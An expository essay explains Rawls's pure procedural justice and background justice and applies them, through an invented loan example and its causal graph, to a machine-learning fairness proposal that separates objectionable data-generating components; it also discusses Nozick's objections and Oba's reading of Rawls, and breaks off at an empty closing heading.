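# Rawls's pure procedural justice as a standard for how machine learning data are produced

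## Rawls's principles and the process behind a data set

Pure procedural justice is the idea that a fair procedure can be the only thing that makes an outcome just. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) made it part of his theory of how a society should distribute rights, opportunities and income. Researchers in machine learning, which builds programs that learn to predict from past records, have since borrowed the idea. In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023), published by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, Tang, Wang and colleagues turned two of Rawls's principles into requirements on the process that generates such records.

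In an invented example, a bank uses a trained model to decide on loans. The model has learned from past borrowers' files how education and work history relate to repayment, and the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 75 percent. A woman with four years of education after the age of sixteen and four years of steady employment in the last ten applies for a loan. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 70 percent, and the bank turns her down. A man with the same education and six years of steady employment scores 76 percent and gets the loan. The model had no information about either applicant's sex.

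One way to judge whether the refusal was fair is to look at results. The bank could check whether it approves the same share of women as of men among those who would repay, which Tang and colleagues class as an outcome-based standard. This check needs only a tally of decisions and repayments. The other way is to ask how the result came about, including why the woman has two fewer years of work experience. She may have spent them travelling, or employers may have passed her over for men with the same qualifications. Her file, her score and the bank's decision are identical in both cases, so anyone who thinks the two cases differ in fairness must be judging something other than the result. Research on fair machine learning divides along a similar line. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) contrasts measures based on statistics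 of the predictions with those based on a causal model of where the data came from, and associates much of the causal work with a procedural emphasis.

### The two principles and what they govern

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), is concerned with the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions taken together as one system. His examples include the constitution, the family, competitive markets and private property in the means of production. He starts with these institutions because their effects are deep and begin early. People are born into different social positions, the institutions favour some of those positions over others, and nobody can have earned a starting place. Rawls left open whether principles that suit the basic structure would also suit private associations or smaller groups,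 and thought they might not.

Rawls proposed two principles for the basic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* reproduces his final wording of the first, which gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone else. The principle protects a specific list of liberties, including the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom from arbitrary arrest and the right to personal property. The list does not include liberty in general or freedom of contract in the laissez-faire sense, so a bank could not invoke the first principle to defend lending to whomever it likes.

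The second principle covers social and economic inequalities and has two parts. One part, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. This requires more than a ban on discrimination in hiring, since a child whose parents could not pay for a good school may lose the chance at a job long before applying for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if talent and willingness are spread evenly across social classes, roughly a quarter of the people in any broad type of occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families.

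The second part, the difference principle, requires social and economic inequalities to be arranged to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The same encyclopedia entry compares hypothetical economies by the average income each would give to three groups over a lifetime. One gives the bottom, middle and top groups 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000. Another gives them 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. The difference principle selects the first of these because the bottom group earns more in it, even though the middle and top groups would earn more in the second.

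Rawls puts these demands in a strict order, which he calls serial or lexical. It works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. Under reasonably favourable conditions, a gain under a lower principle cannot justify a loss under a higher one. A government that conscripts soldiers may not exempt college students because educated civilians make the economy grow. Likewise, a society may not reserve its best schools for the children of the rich, even if the resulting growth would raise the incomes of the poorest.

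Rawls needed a measure of who is better or worse off that did not depend on any one person's idea of a good life. He used primary goods, which are things citizens need whatever their plans. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, lists five kinds and matches them to the principles. Equal liberty governs basic rights, freedom of movement and choice of occupation. Fair equality of opportunity governs access to offices and positions of responsibility, and the difference principle governs income and wealth. The fifth kind, the social bases of self-respect, depends on all the principles together. A loan is not on the list, but it affects income and wealth, and it also affects opportunity for someone who wants to train or start a business.

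In the simplest version of the theory, the least advantaged are the members of the income class with the lowest prospects over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests unskilled labourers, or people with less than half the median wealth and income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that this is a social position, judged by the prospects of representative members of broad social classes, and that different people may occupy it under different institutions. Women as such are therefore not the least advantaged, and neither is any racial group. Rawls did, however, allow sex or race to define a separate position where a society gives people unequal basic rights or opportunities because of it. The refused applicant would not qualify because of her sex alone, but she might if her society treats women unequally in this way, or if her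 income prospects are very low.

### The loan as a causal graph

To judge the process behind the refusal, we need an account of how the two missing years of work came about, and a causal graph can record that account. The graph's nodes are variables, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from each direct cause to its effect. Tang and colleagues call one variable a direct cause of another if intervening on the first changes the distribution of the second while every other variable is held fixed. The arrows may not form a loop.

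A small graph for the bank has four nodes (sex, education, work history and repayment) and four edges:

| Edge | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Sex → work history | Among people with the same education, being a woman changes how many years of steady work a person gets |
| Education → work history | More education brings steadier employment |
| Education → repayment | Among people with the same work history, the better educated repay more often |
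| Work history → repayment | Among people with the same education, those with more years of work repay more often |

The missing edges also represent claims. The graph has no arrow from sex to education, which implies that women and men in this population get the same schooling. It also has no arrow from sex to repayment, which implies that women and men with the same education and work history are equally reliable borrowers.

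Repayment is the label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Sex is the protected feature, a characteristic on which unequal treatment is suspect. Each node that has arrows coming in also has a mechanism, the rule that turns the values of its direct causes into a value of its own. For the two applicants the mechanisms might be these:

- Years of work = 4 + 0.5 × years of education − 2 if the person is a woman, plus or minus chance.
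- Chance of repaying = 0.50 + 0.02 × years of education + 0.03 × years of work.

With four years of education and average luck, the woman has 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 years of work, and her chance of repaying is 0.50 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.70. The man has six years of work and a chance of 0.76. The whole gap of six percentage points comes from the "− 2" in the first mechanism, which gives the woman two fewer years of work, each worth three points. The bank's model has to learn only the second mechanism, which does not include sex. The model can therefore be perfectly accurate without using sex and still reproduce the effects of whatever happened to the woman in the labour market.

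The mechanisms can also take the form of probabilities. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) follows the standard treatment, in which each node has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes, and the distribution of complete records is the product of all of them:

P(sex, education, work, repayment) = P(sex) × P(education) × P(work | sex, education) × P(repayment | education, work)

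The vertical bar means "given". This factorisation matters for fairness because it breaks the process into separate steps. A critic can object to the step that produces work history without objecting to the step that produces repayment.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis about people's lives, and it often can't be settled by data alone. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied several causal discovery procedures, which infer a graph's arrows from statistical patterns, to the same public data set, UCI Adult. Pathways that matter for fairness were visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure.

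### Two ways in which data are produced

So far, "process" has meant what happened to people before their data were recorded, such as schooling, hiring, promotion and the division of work at home. The term "data-generating process" usually refers to this chain of causes, which produces the features and outcomes in the records. Records of it can be completely accurate and still reflect injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) gives the example of historic crime data from a neighbourhood where crime is concentrated because of racial segregation, disinvestment and poor schools. Correcting clerical errors in the police files would not remove the effects of those conditions from the data.

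People also produce data in a more literal sense when they collect, label and sometimes synthesise records. Collecting includes choosing whose files to keep and which columns to fill. The bank, for example, learns about repayment only from people it lent to, so it has no labels for the applicants it refused. Labelling requires someone to decide what counts as repaid, including whether a borrower who paid three months late is a success or a failure. Synthesising means generating artificial records with a program, which the bank might do if its archive held few records of women with long careers.

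Choices like these are easy to overlook in standard research data. In the version of UCI Adult that Tang and colleagues used, the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Raising the threshold to $60,000 would change some people's labels from success to failure without changing their pay. Their causal graph for these records omits race, capital gains and capital losses. Their second data set, Folktables, draws on US census surveys. They took records from three states and, following earlier practice, kept only people under 65 with incomes of at most $30,000.

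The same refusal can come from either source. Suppose that employers treated the woman fairly and she worked for six of the last ten years, two of them part-time, but the bank's form counts only full-time jobs. Her file again shows four years, and the model again scores her at 70 percent. The record is wrong, and the bank can correct it by counting her part-time work. If employers instead passed her over, the four years are correct and a recount won't help. A standard for how data are produced has to specify which of these problems it covers, because they need different remedies and different people are responsible for them.

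Some researchers use the phrase "procedural fairness" in another sense. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) uses it to describe how a model reaches decisions. Its experiments include training deliberately unfair models on unbiased data, so that any unfairness in the results would have to come from the model.

### The proposal

Tang and colleagues use "procedural fairness" to mean the fairness of the data-generating process itself. They treat automated decision-making as "a microcosm of social institutions" and apply to the process behind a prediction the standards Rawls applied to the basic structure. They take two requirements from his second principle, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, and impose both on the process instead of using them to grade the predictions. None of their requirements corresponds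 to his first principle, equal basic liberties. Their motive is pure procedural justice, in which there is no independent criterion for the right outcome, so an outcome's fairness depends entirely on the procedure that produced it. In practice, someone must sort the edges of the causal graph into objectionable components, which carry unfair influence, and neutral ones, and the model should then predict from the neutral components alone. In the bank's graph, the edge from sex to work history is the obvious candidate for the objectionable group, while the edge from education to repayment would probably stay as it is. This sorting changes only the model's version of the process and leaves the applicant's actual career as it was. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls ranked his principles and that he was writing about social institutions, a much wider subject than one data-generating process,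 but they still think the borrowing is worthwhile.

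## Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

In section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explains pure procedural justice by comparing it with perfect and imperfect procedural justice. He distinguishes the three first by whether there is an independent criterion, a standard for the right outcome that people can state without referring to the procedure. If there is one, he then asks whether any procedure is sure to meet it.

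| Kind | Is there an independent criterion? | Is any procedure sure to meet it? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect procedural justice | Yes | Yes | Dividing a cake |
| Imperfect procedural justice | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure procedural justice | No | The question does not arise | Fair gambling |

### Rawls's examples

Rawls imagines several people sharing a cake and assumes that equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and chooses last. If the pieces are unequal, the others will leave the smallest for the cutter. With four people, the smallest piece can't be more than a quarter of the cake, so the cutter does best by making all the pieces equal. Rawls admits that this assumes, among other things, that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible.

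Whether a procedure is perfect also depends on the criterion. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes a version for two people in which one cuts and the other chooses, which guarantees each at least half the cake by their own estimation. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser cares only for chocolate. The cutter cuts where the flavours meet, and the chooser takes the chocolate. The chooser gets everything they wanted and the cutter gets exactly half, so the procedure meets the "at least half" standard but fails a standard of equal satisfaction. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

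In a criminal trial, the right outcome is a guilty verdict if and only if the defendant committed the offence. This standard is independent of the procedure because it doesn't depend on juries or rules of evidence. But no set of rules always leads to the right verdict, and a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice and attributes it to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than human fault. Lawmakers can still compare rules by how often they lead to the right verdict.

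A trial can also be fair or unfair regardless of its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* suggests asking whether a procedure gives people an adequate chance to put their case, and whether it forces them to reveal humiliating personal information. It cites psychological studies in which people often cared more about being treated fairly by institutions than about how they fared. A court that refused to hear a guilty defendant would wrong that person even if its verdict was correct. A fair hearing therefore has value of its own, although it can't make a wrong verdict correct.

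In fair gambling, the procedure itself makes the outcome right. Suppose three friends each bring $100 and bet on coin tosses. A $10 bet at even odds has an expected gain of zero, since ½ × $10 − ½ × $10 = 0. If the friends bet voluntarily and nobody cheats, Rawls holds that their final holdings are "fair, or at least not unfair", whatever they are. One friend might go home with $250, another with $50 and the third with nothing. Any other split of the $300 could also have come from fair bets, and would have been equally fair. The phrase "or at least not unfair" implies only that the losers have no complaint, not that the winner deserved the money.

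Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income and wealth in a similar way, by designing the social system so that any result it produces is just, at least within a certain range. One practical advantage is that nobody has to keep track of every change in every person's position. On this view, no one can say in the abstract whether one division of a given stock of goods among particular people is better than another, because that depends on the system that produced the goods and on what people did in good faith under its rules. Rawls contrasts this with allocative justice, which applies when the people receiving the goods did not produce them and have no prior claims on them. In that case, he thinks it natural to share the goods according to desires and needs.

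### Pure and impure procedures

"Perfect" and "pure" are easy to confuse. OpenStax's textbook chapter on *A Theory of Justice* gives dividing a cake as Rawls's example of pure procedural justice, although it also mentions the independent standard that makes the case perfect. The *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* entry reduces the confusion by grouping perfect and imperfect procedural justice together as impure. In the impure cases, a procedure is just because of the outcomes it produces, whereas in the pure case the procedure is what makes the outcomes just.

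A surprising result can itself be a reason to change an imperfect procedure, but not a pure one. If DNA tests showed that a fifth of the people a court had convicted were innocent, that would be a reason to change the rules of evidence, whereas a lottery would not need changing because left-handed people won most of this year's prizes. Results can still be evidence about a pure procedure. If the organiser's cousin holds one ticket in a thousand and wins two draws in a row, a one-in-a-million event, most people would suspect cheating. If there was cheating, it made the draw unfair, and the cousin's wins are only evidence of it.

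Rawls uses the same contrast to distinguish his theory from utilitarianism, which judges institutions by the total satisfaction they produce. A utilitarian has an independent criterion for every distribution, at least in principle, and regards institutions as more or less reliable ways of meeting it. Rawls points out that on this view the basic structure of society is a case of imperfect procedural justice, like the trial.

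### Why someone must carry the procedure out

People who have an independent criterion for a just outcome can sometimes skip the procedure. Someone with a kitchen scale could cut the cake into equal pieces and hand them round, and the division would be just as fair. Rawls insists that a pure procedure, such as fair gambling, "must actually be carried out", because there is no independent criterion that could show that a particular outcome is just.

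If the three friends had placed no bets and one of them had taken $150 from the others' wallets, they could still have ended up with $250, $50 and nothing. Rawls argues that if holdings were fair merely because a series of fair bets could have produced them, almost any distribution of goods would count as fair, since almost any could have resulted from fair gambles. The holdings after the theft are unfair only because of how they came about.

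Rawls made the same demand of whole societies. In *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality*, Oba quotes Rawls's later statement that a fair distribution requires "the actual working of a fair social process over time". A government could not meet this demand by calculating the incomes a just society would probably have produced and paying them out.

Rawls's original position seems to conflict with the requirement that a pure procedure actually be carried out. In this thought experiment, people choose principles of justice without knowing how those principles will affect them personally. *The Globalization of What?* (Poama, 2012) treats it as Rawls's main example of a pure procedure and quotes his aim of setting it up so that "any principles agreed to will be just". But nobody has ever met under such conditions, and Rawls notes that Kant, whose social contract theory he builds on, was clear that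 the original agreement is hypothetical.

A possible defence is that the original position, unlike a gamble, does not have to be carried out. Gamblers have to place their bets because the bets could end in many different ways. People in the original position know nothing that would set them apart from one another, so if they all reason alike they should reach the same agreement, and anyone can work through that reasoning at any time. The defence fails if the reasoning could lead to more than one set of principles. It also would not excuse a society from carrying out a fair economic process, since luck and personal choices leave many possible distributions of income.

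### Harder cases

Suppose that a school has 100 places and 300 applicants, and draws names from a drum. If all the children have equally strong claims, each is owed an equal chance rather than a place, and the draw is a pure procedure. If the places should instead go to the 100 children who would benefit most, there is an independent criterion for the right outcome. The draw is then an imperfect procedure, and a poor one, because on average it picks only about 33 of those children. The draw is the same in both cases, so we can't classify it until we have decided what the children are owed. Even a properly run draw may be unfair if some families never had a real chance to enter, which is a question of background justice.

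A marked examination is like the trial in that what the candidates know is independent of the marks, and even a well-run examination can get it wrong. A candidate who knows more chemistry but has a headache might score 71 while a weaker candidate scores 74. However, if the rules promise a prize to the highest mark, the weaker candidate has a claim to it. Rawls's theory supports this claim, because it makes people's entitlements depend on what they do under public rules. The marks can therefore be wrong about who knows more chemistry and still settle correctly who gets the prize. Poama would probably still call the examination impure, since he describes the objective of a sports competition as making sure that the best contender wins. A prediction of loan repayment resembles the examination in some ways, but it is harder to say whether it fits any of the three kinds.

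A coin toss can be a pure procedure on its own or within limits set by an independent criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a toss to decide which team starts a game, where neither team has any claim to go first. An employer choosing between the two best applicants for a job has already used an independent criterion to rule out everyone else. If the two are equally qualified, a toss between them is a pure procedure. If they only appear equal because the employer's test is too crude to tell them apart, one of them is the right choice and the toss will pick the wrong person half the time. In a true tie, the employer must actually toss the coin, because choosing a friend and pointing out that the coin might have landed that way repeats the thief's argument.

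Suppose that an organiser rigs a lottery so that ticket 412 wins, and that an honest draw would have picked ticket 412 too. By Rawls's definition the result is not fair, because nobody carried out the fair procedure. The natural remedy is a new draw, even though it will probably leave the holder of ticket 412 with nothing. In the impure cases, a corrupted procedure can still produce the right result. If someone bribes the cake cutter, who then cuts equal pieces anyway, the shares are still fair. If someone bribes a jury to convict a guilty defendant, the verdict is still correct, although the defendant has a serious complaint about the trial.

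The case is harder to settle if the organiser chose ticket 412 at random before rigging the draw. Every ticket then had an equal chance, but the advertised draw was a sham. The organiser carried out the fair procedure if that procedure is "give every ticket an equal chance", but not if it is "hold the draw that the players agreed to". Rawls's conditions that players bet voluntarily and that no one cheats favour the second description, since people bought their tickets on the understanding that the draw would be real.

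### An objection to the line between perfect and imperfect

Martin Gustafsson argued in *On Rawls's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Procedural Justice* (2004), published in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, that perfect and imperfect procedural justice differ only in how we specify the procedure. Rawls's caveats about the cake can illustrate an argument of this sort. He assumes a cutter who can cut evenly and wants a large piece. Without those assumptions, a clumsy or generous cutter will sometimes produce unequal shares, and the procedure is imperfect. If we make equally helpful assumptions about the trial, such as that witnesses tell the truth and jurors never misread the evidence, the court will always reach the right verdict and the trial becomes perfect.

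Poama, who lists Gustafsson among his opponents, maintains that criminal justice is imperfect because existing legal procedures can't guarantee true verdicts. He is right about courts, but this doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument, since real cake cutters can't guarantee equal slices either.

A more promising approach is to compare what the assumptions take for granted. A cutter who can cut evenly might still choose not to, and the rule about taking the last piece supplies a reason to cut evenly. The rule therefore helps produce the equal division even if we assume a skilful and greedy cutter. To guarantee correct verdicts, we would have to assume that the evidence is always sufficient and that jurors always read it correctly. But trials exist to find the truth from incomplete and unreliable evidence, so under these assumptions the rules of the trial would contribute little.

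This reply still leaves the boundary somewhat loose, because people can disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Rawls's wording allows for that, since he says that in the imperfect case no *feasible* procedure is sure to succeed, and what is feasible depends on the people and evidence available. The objection does not affect the line between pure and impure procedures, which depends only on whether there is an independent criterion.

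### Objections to the idea of a pure procedure

Other critics have attacked the category of pure procedural justice itself, including William Nelson in *The Very Idea of Pure Procedural Justice* (*Ethics*, 1980). *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) argues that a theory that derives justice from a social contract, such as Hobbes's or Rawls's, is either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural.

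Gambling can illustrate the dilemma. Suppose two people toss a coin after agreeing that the loser will become the winner's slave. The odds are even and nobody cheats, yet most people would reject the result. If we accept it anyway, we have a pure procedure with an unjust outcome. If we forbid the bet because slavery is wrong, we are relying on a standard for outcomes that did not come from the procedure.

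Rawls can answer part of this. A pure procedure needs moral standards, but these can apply to the procedure itself. The requirement that every lottery ticket have an equal chance is a moral one, but it doesn't specify who should win. Rawls also claimed only that outcomes are just if they fall within a certain range, and his first principle, which protects basic liberties, would exclude slavery from that range. But this means that a standard from outside the bet decides which stakes are allowed, and the procedure decides only among the remaining outcomes.

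The difference principle faces a similar challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to illustrate what the philosopher Robert Nozick called an end-state theory, which defines justice by some overall property of a distribution (here, that the lowest position is as high as it can be). That property looks like an independent criterion. If it is, a society governed by the principle would be a case of imperfect procedural justice.

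Oba defends Rawls by distinguishing between causing a pattern of distribution and fixating on it. On this reading, the difference principle governs how a society designs its institutions. Those institutions may make extreme inequality very unlikely, but nobody later adjusts people's shares to meet a target. Many distributions are acceptable, and a departure from the usual pattern need not be a moral loss if the procedures remain fair.

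This is convincing for the shares of particular people. We can't use the difference principle to decide whether one labourer should earn $30,000 and another $32,000, because that depends on what each does under the rules. It is less convincing for the prospects of the least advantaged as a group. To choose between two economic systems, a society that follows the principle has to compare how well each would serve that group, and it can describe the better result without knowing how any particular person came by their income. Rawls's theory may therefore be purely procedural about individual shares but still rely on a standard for results in the choice of institutions.

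## Why a pure procedure needs fair background conditions

In Rawls's gambling example, the procedure is fair partly because of conditions that hold before anyone bets, which he calls the background circumstances. The players join freely, the odds are even and nobody cheats. If one player joins only because another threatens to call in a debt, even odds won't make the result fair.

Rawls applies the same reasoning to an economy. Background justice means the social conditions that a society must maintain for the results of fair dealings to count as just. Rawls can impose demanding principles and still treat people's shares as a matter of pure procedure, because the principles describe what the procedure must be like, as the requirement of even odds does for a bet, and leave open who ends up with what. Unless a society satisfies fair equality of opportunity, Rawls writes, distributive justice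 "could not be left to take care of itself".

This also affects which complaints count. For Rawls, a bricklayer who earns $180 a day while another earns $200 can complain of social injustice only if the basic structure is open to criticism from the standpoint of a representative person in some social position, such as that of an unskilled worker.

### Dividing goods and designing a system

Rawls's question about distribution is easy to confuse with the question of allocative justice, which is how to divide a given stock of goods among known people. Suppose a relief agency has twelve sacks of rice for three households of two, four and six people. No household grew the rice or has a prior claim to it, so it seems natural to give each household one sack per person.

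Suppose that the same households grew the twelve sacks themselves on a cooperative farm, under a rule that gives one sack for every ten days of work. The household of two worked 60 days, the household of four worked 40 and the household of six worked 20, so they receive six, four and two sacks. Dividing the harvest by need would break the terms on which they all worked. If they had expected such a division, they might have grown a different amount. As Rawls points out, the rules of an economy help determine what people produce, how much they produce and what each may claim, so there is no fixed stock to divide independently of those rules.

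The farm's members can still take need into account. Before planting, they could adopt a rule that reserves three sacks for large households, so that everyone could plan around it. For Rawls, justice depends on whether the farm's rules are fair. If they are, the members should honour the claims that arise under them.

Rawls sets allocative justice apart partly because it leads towards utilitarianism. If goods already exist and nobody has a claim to them, one obvious policy is to distribute them to produce the most satisfaction, and a utilitarian extends that policy to a whole society.

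### Rules, background and repair

In a 2020 paper in the *Archiv für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie*, Oba divides Rawls's procedure into three components. *Direct rules of transactions* govern what people may do and what they become entitled to by doing it. *Constraints of background justice* secure the conditions under which people deal with one another. *Adjustive interventions* correct the gradual erosion of those conditions.

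| Component | In a sports league | In Rawls's preferred economy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rules of transactions | Rules of play, with penalties for cheating | Constitutional rights, a competitive market, laws on property and production |
| Constraints of background justice | Teams matched closely enough for a real contest | Good public education, health care open to all, limits on political donations |
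| Adjustive interventions | The draft of new players | Taxes on income and inheritance |

The last column describes what Rawls called a property-owning democracy, in which access to productive assets and training is widespread. The limits on donations protect what he called the fair value of the political liberties. A poor citizen and a rich one may have the same rights to vote and stand for office, but those rights are worth much less to the poor citizen if money buys influence.

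Rawls used the sports draft as an illustration. In some professional leagues, teams choose new players in reverse order of the previous season's results, so the weakest team chooses first. Oba considers what might happen without this rule. Richer rivals could hire away a weak team's best players whenever it began to improve. The bottom team might give up on winning and try to draw crowds with good-looking players, or with rough play that it knew the referees would penalise. Every match could still follow the rules, but the league would no longer be very competitive.

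The draft responds to results without reversing them. Last season's champions keep their title, and nobody adds points to a losing team's score. The draft generally aims to keep the teams fairly evenly matched, but many different final tables fit that aim. Because the league announces the rule in advance, teams can plan around it, and a team with nothing left to play for may even see an advantage in losing its last few games. A repair rule changes how people behave, so a society has to judge it as part of the procedure, not as a correction from outside.

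In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls renamed his view "pure background procedural justice". Oba quotes him explaining that he added "background" to indicate that the basic structure must include certain rules "so that this system remains fair over time". On Oba's reading, officials who repair existing institutions should compare them with institutions that work as the two principles require, rather than compare people's incomes with an ideal set of incomes. An inheritance tax is justified, for example, if large fortunes are giving some children much better prospects than equally talented and willing children from poorer families have.

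Repairs of this kind make the procedure less neutral than a bare set of rules for buying and selling. Oba accepts this but argues that a procedure without repairs might be purely procedural but would not stay just. The philosopher Alan Thomas groups background conditions and repairs under the name "adjusted procedural justice". Oba separates the two because background conditions matter even in the short term, whereas the need for repair appears only when we consider how institutions last.

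### Fair starts and fair exchanges

Some people who judge distributions by their history think fewer background conditions are necessary. Rawls called the main alternative a historical process view and attributed it to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke and to Robert Nozick. On this view, a fair starting point and fair exchanges are enough to make a distribution just. Rawls called his own position a social process view because it focuses on the institutions within which people make exchanges.

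In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) sets out a theory with three principles. The principle of acquisition states how people may come to own things that nobody owned before. The principle of transfer covers sales and gifts and rules out theft and fraud. The principle of rectification deals with past violations of the other two. If these principles entitle everyone to what they hold, the distribution is just.

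Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in a proof, because just steps from a just situation lead only to just situations, as valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. But he notes that while a conclusion is true if someone *could* validly derive it from true premises, a thief is not entitled to stolen goods merely because the victims could have given them away. Nozick therefore agrees with Rawls that a fair process must actually take place.

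They disagree about whether a long series of fair steps preserves justice. Suppose the three friends, who started with $100 each, keep making $10 bets at even odds until one of them has all $300. This will eventually happen, and each friend has a one-in-three chance of being the winner. Every bet was fair, and among friends the effects may end when they go home. In a society, however, the results of one round help set the conditions for the next. The winner's children may attend a school that the losers' children can't afford, and then compete with them for the same jobs. Unlike the rules of inference in Nozick's comparison, which work as well at the thousandth step as at the first, free exchanges can undermine the conditions that made earlier exchanges fair.

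Nozick could reply that nobody has wronged the losers' children, because their parents lost money in ways they had agreed to and the children have no claim on anyone else's holdings. He and Rawls disagree about whether a child's poor prospects can be unjust when no one broke a rule to cause them. Rawls thinks they can, because a society chooses its rules on schooling and inheritance and could choose others.

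According to Oba, the historical view places minimal limits on social conditions, such as restrictions on violence and extreme poverty. It also allows for repair through Nozick's principle of rectification, but only to remedy earlier violations, whereas Rawls's repairs are necessary even in a society where everyone has always behaved properly.

### Nozick's charge and Rawls's reply

Nozick called a principle patterned if it makes people's shares vary with some natural dimension, such as merit, need or effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* notes that he criticized both patterned and end-state theories, and that the difference principle was an especially important target.

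Nozick's best-known argument involves the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, called D1. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket. A million people come to watch him over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Under D1, the spectators were entitled to their money, and they chose to spend it this way. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick asks how the new distribution, D2, could be unjust. If it isn't, justice does not require the pattern in D1. A government that insists on that pattern anyway must continually stop people from making such payments or take the money back.

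Rawls replied that his principles regulate institutions and do not prescribe a distribution. Oba quotes him as saying that they do not require shares to fit "any observable pattern", including equality, at any given time. They also do not require the Gini coefficient to stay within a fixed range. This coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

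On this account, Rawls favours a particular system of rules, whereas the Chamberlain example depends on the assumption that he favours a particular distribution. Suppose the rules include a 40 percent tax on very high earnings. Chamberlain signs his contract knowing this, pays $100,000 in tax and keeps $150,000. No official checks whether the season's ticket sales have disturbed D1, and nobody stops the spectators from buying tickets. Chamberlain may still be far richer than his neighbours after tax, and he is entitled to what he keeps.

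This is a good answer to the charge of constant meddling, since a tax with published rates is at least as predictable as the draft. It does less to answer Nozick's moral objection. He had already considered periodic interference, and held that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". If Chamberlain has a right to the whole $250,000 before the tax rules apply, announcing the tax in advance doesn't make it acceptable. Rawls denies that Chamberlain has this right, because on his theory people's entitlements to income depend on the rules of a just system, including its taxes. The Chamberlain example can't settle this disagreement, because Nozick already assumes in it that D1 gave people full control over their money.

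### Choosing within a permitted range

A society that accepts both principles must still decide details, such as its inheritance tax rate. Rawls imagines a four-stage sequence for this. People choose the principles in the original position, draw up a constitution, pass laws, and finally apply the laws to particular cases. They learn more about their society at each stage, and their earlier decisions limit their later ones.

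Rawls regards lawmaking as imperfect procedural justice. His two principles of justice supply an independent criterion for laws, but no feasible constitution can guarantee that a legislature will meet it. He denies that whatever the majority wants is right. But the principles do not always single out one law. Suppose that, on the best available evidence, any inheritance tax rate between 30 and 45 percent might serve the least advantaged best, and the legislature votes for 35 percent. Under what Rawls calls quasi-pure procedural justice, the law is just if it falls within the permitted range and the legislature has actually enacted it in a way that a just constitution authorises.

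The procedure is only "quasi" pure because the vote does not literally define the right answer. A citizen who favours 40 percent may still believe it would be better, but can't convincingly show this from the shared principles. Oba attributes such uncertainty mainly to complex and ambiguous evidence. Rawls notes that the principles themselves may also leave a choice open, as when a society decides how much to save for later generations. More data would narrow the range in the tax example, but it might not help with the savings rate.

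A vote also cannot make a law just if the law falls outside the permitted range. If the legislature abolished all inheritance taxes and fair equality of opportunity collapsed as a result, the law would be unjust even if the members had voted properly.

### Oba's test

Oba uses this analysis to test whether a political theory is a theory of pure procedural justice. The theory's institutions must have all three components, respect the principles and constitution adopted at earlier stages, and not aim for a particular distribution for its own sake. A libertarian system that makes no repairs fails the test, as does a democracy that lets a majority abandon basic liberties. Some forms of basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would also fail if their purpose was to bring about such a distribution.

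Oba describes Gavin Kerr's 2017 classical liberal version of property-owning democracy as giving no special priority to equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity or the fair value of political liberty. On this view, justice consists in maximising the real opportunity of the least advantaged to pursue their own idea of a good life. This criterion is independent, since people can state it without mentioning any procedure. Institutions are then means of increasing that opportunity, and they may fail. Oba therefore concludes that Kerr's theory is a case of imperfect procedural justice.

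However, the difference principle also requires a society to maximise something, the prospects of the least advantaged. A stronger defence of Rawls is that he ranks this principle below equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which are not means to its goal. On Oba's description of Kerr's theory, closing some careers to the children of the poor would be wrong only if it reduced the quantity that justice maximises. A weaker defence is that the difference principle applies only to the choice of institutions and leaves particular shares to the process, because Kerr could say the same about opportunity.

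This defence distinguishes the two theories, but the difference principle still isn't purely procedural, because a society uses it to compare systems by their results. Oba's test therefore works best against theories that use a single quantity to answer every question of justice. If we applied the test strictly to each principle separately, it would count against part of Rawls's own theory.

### What the procedure must contain

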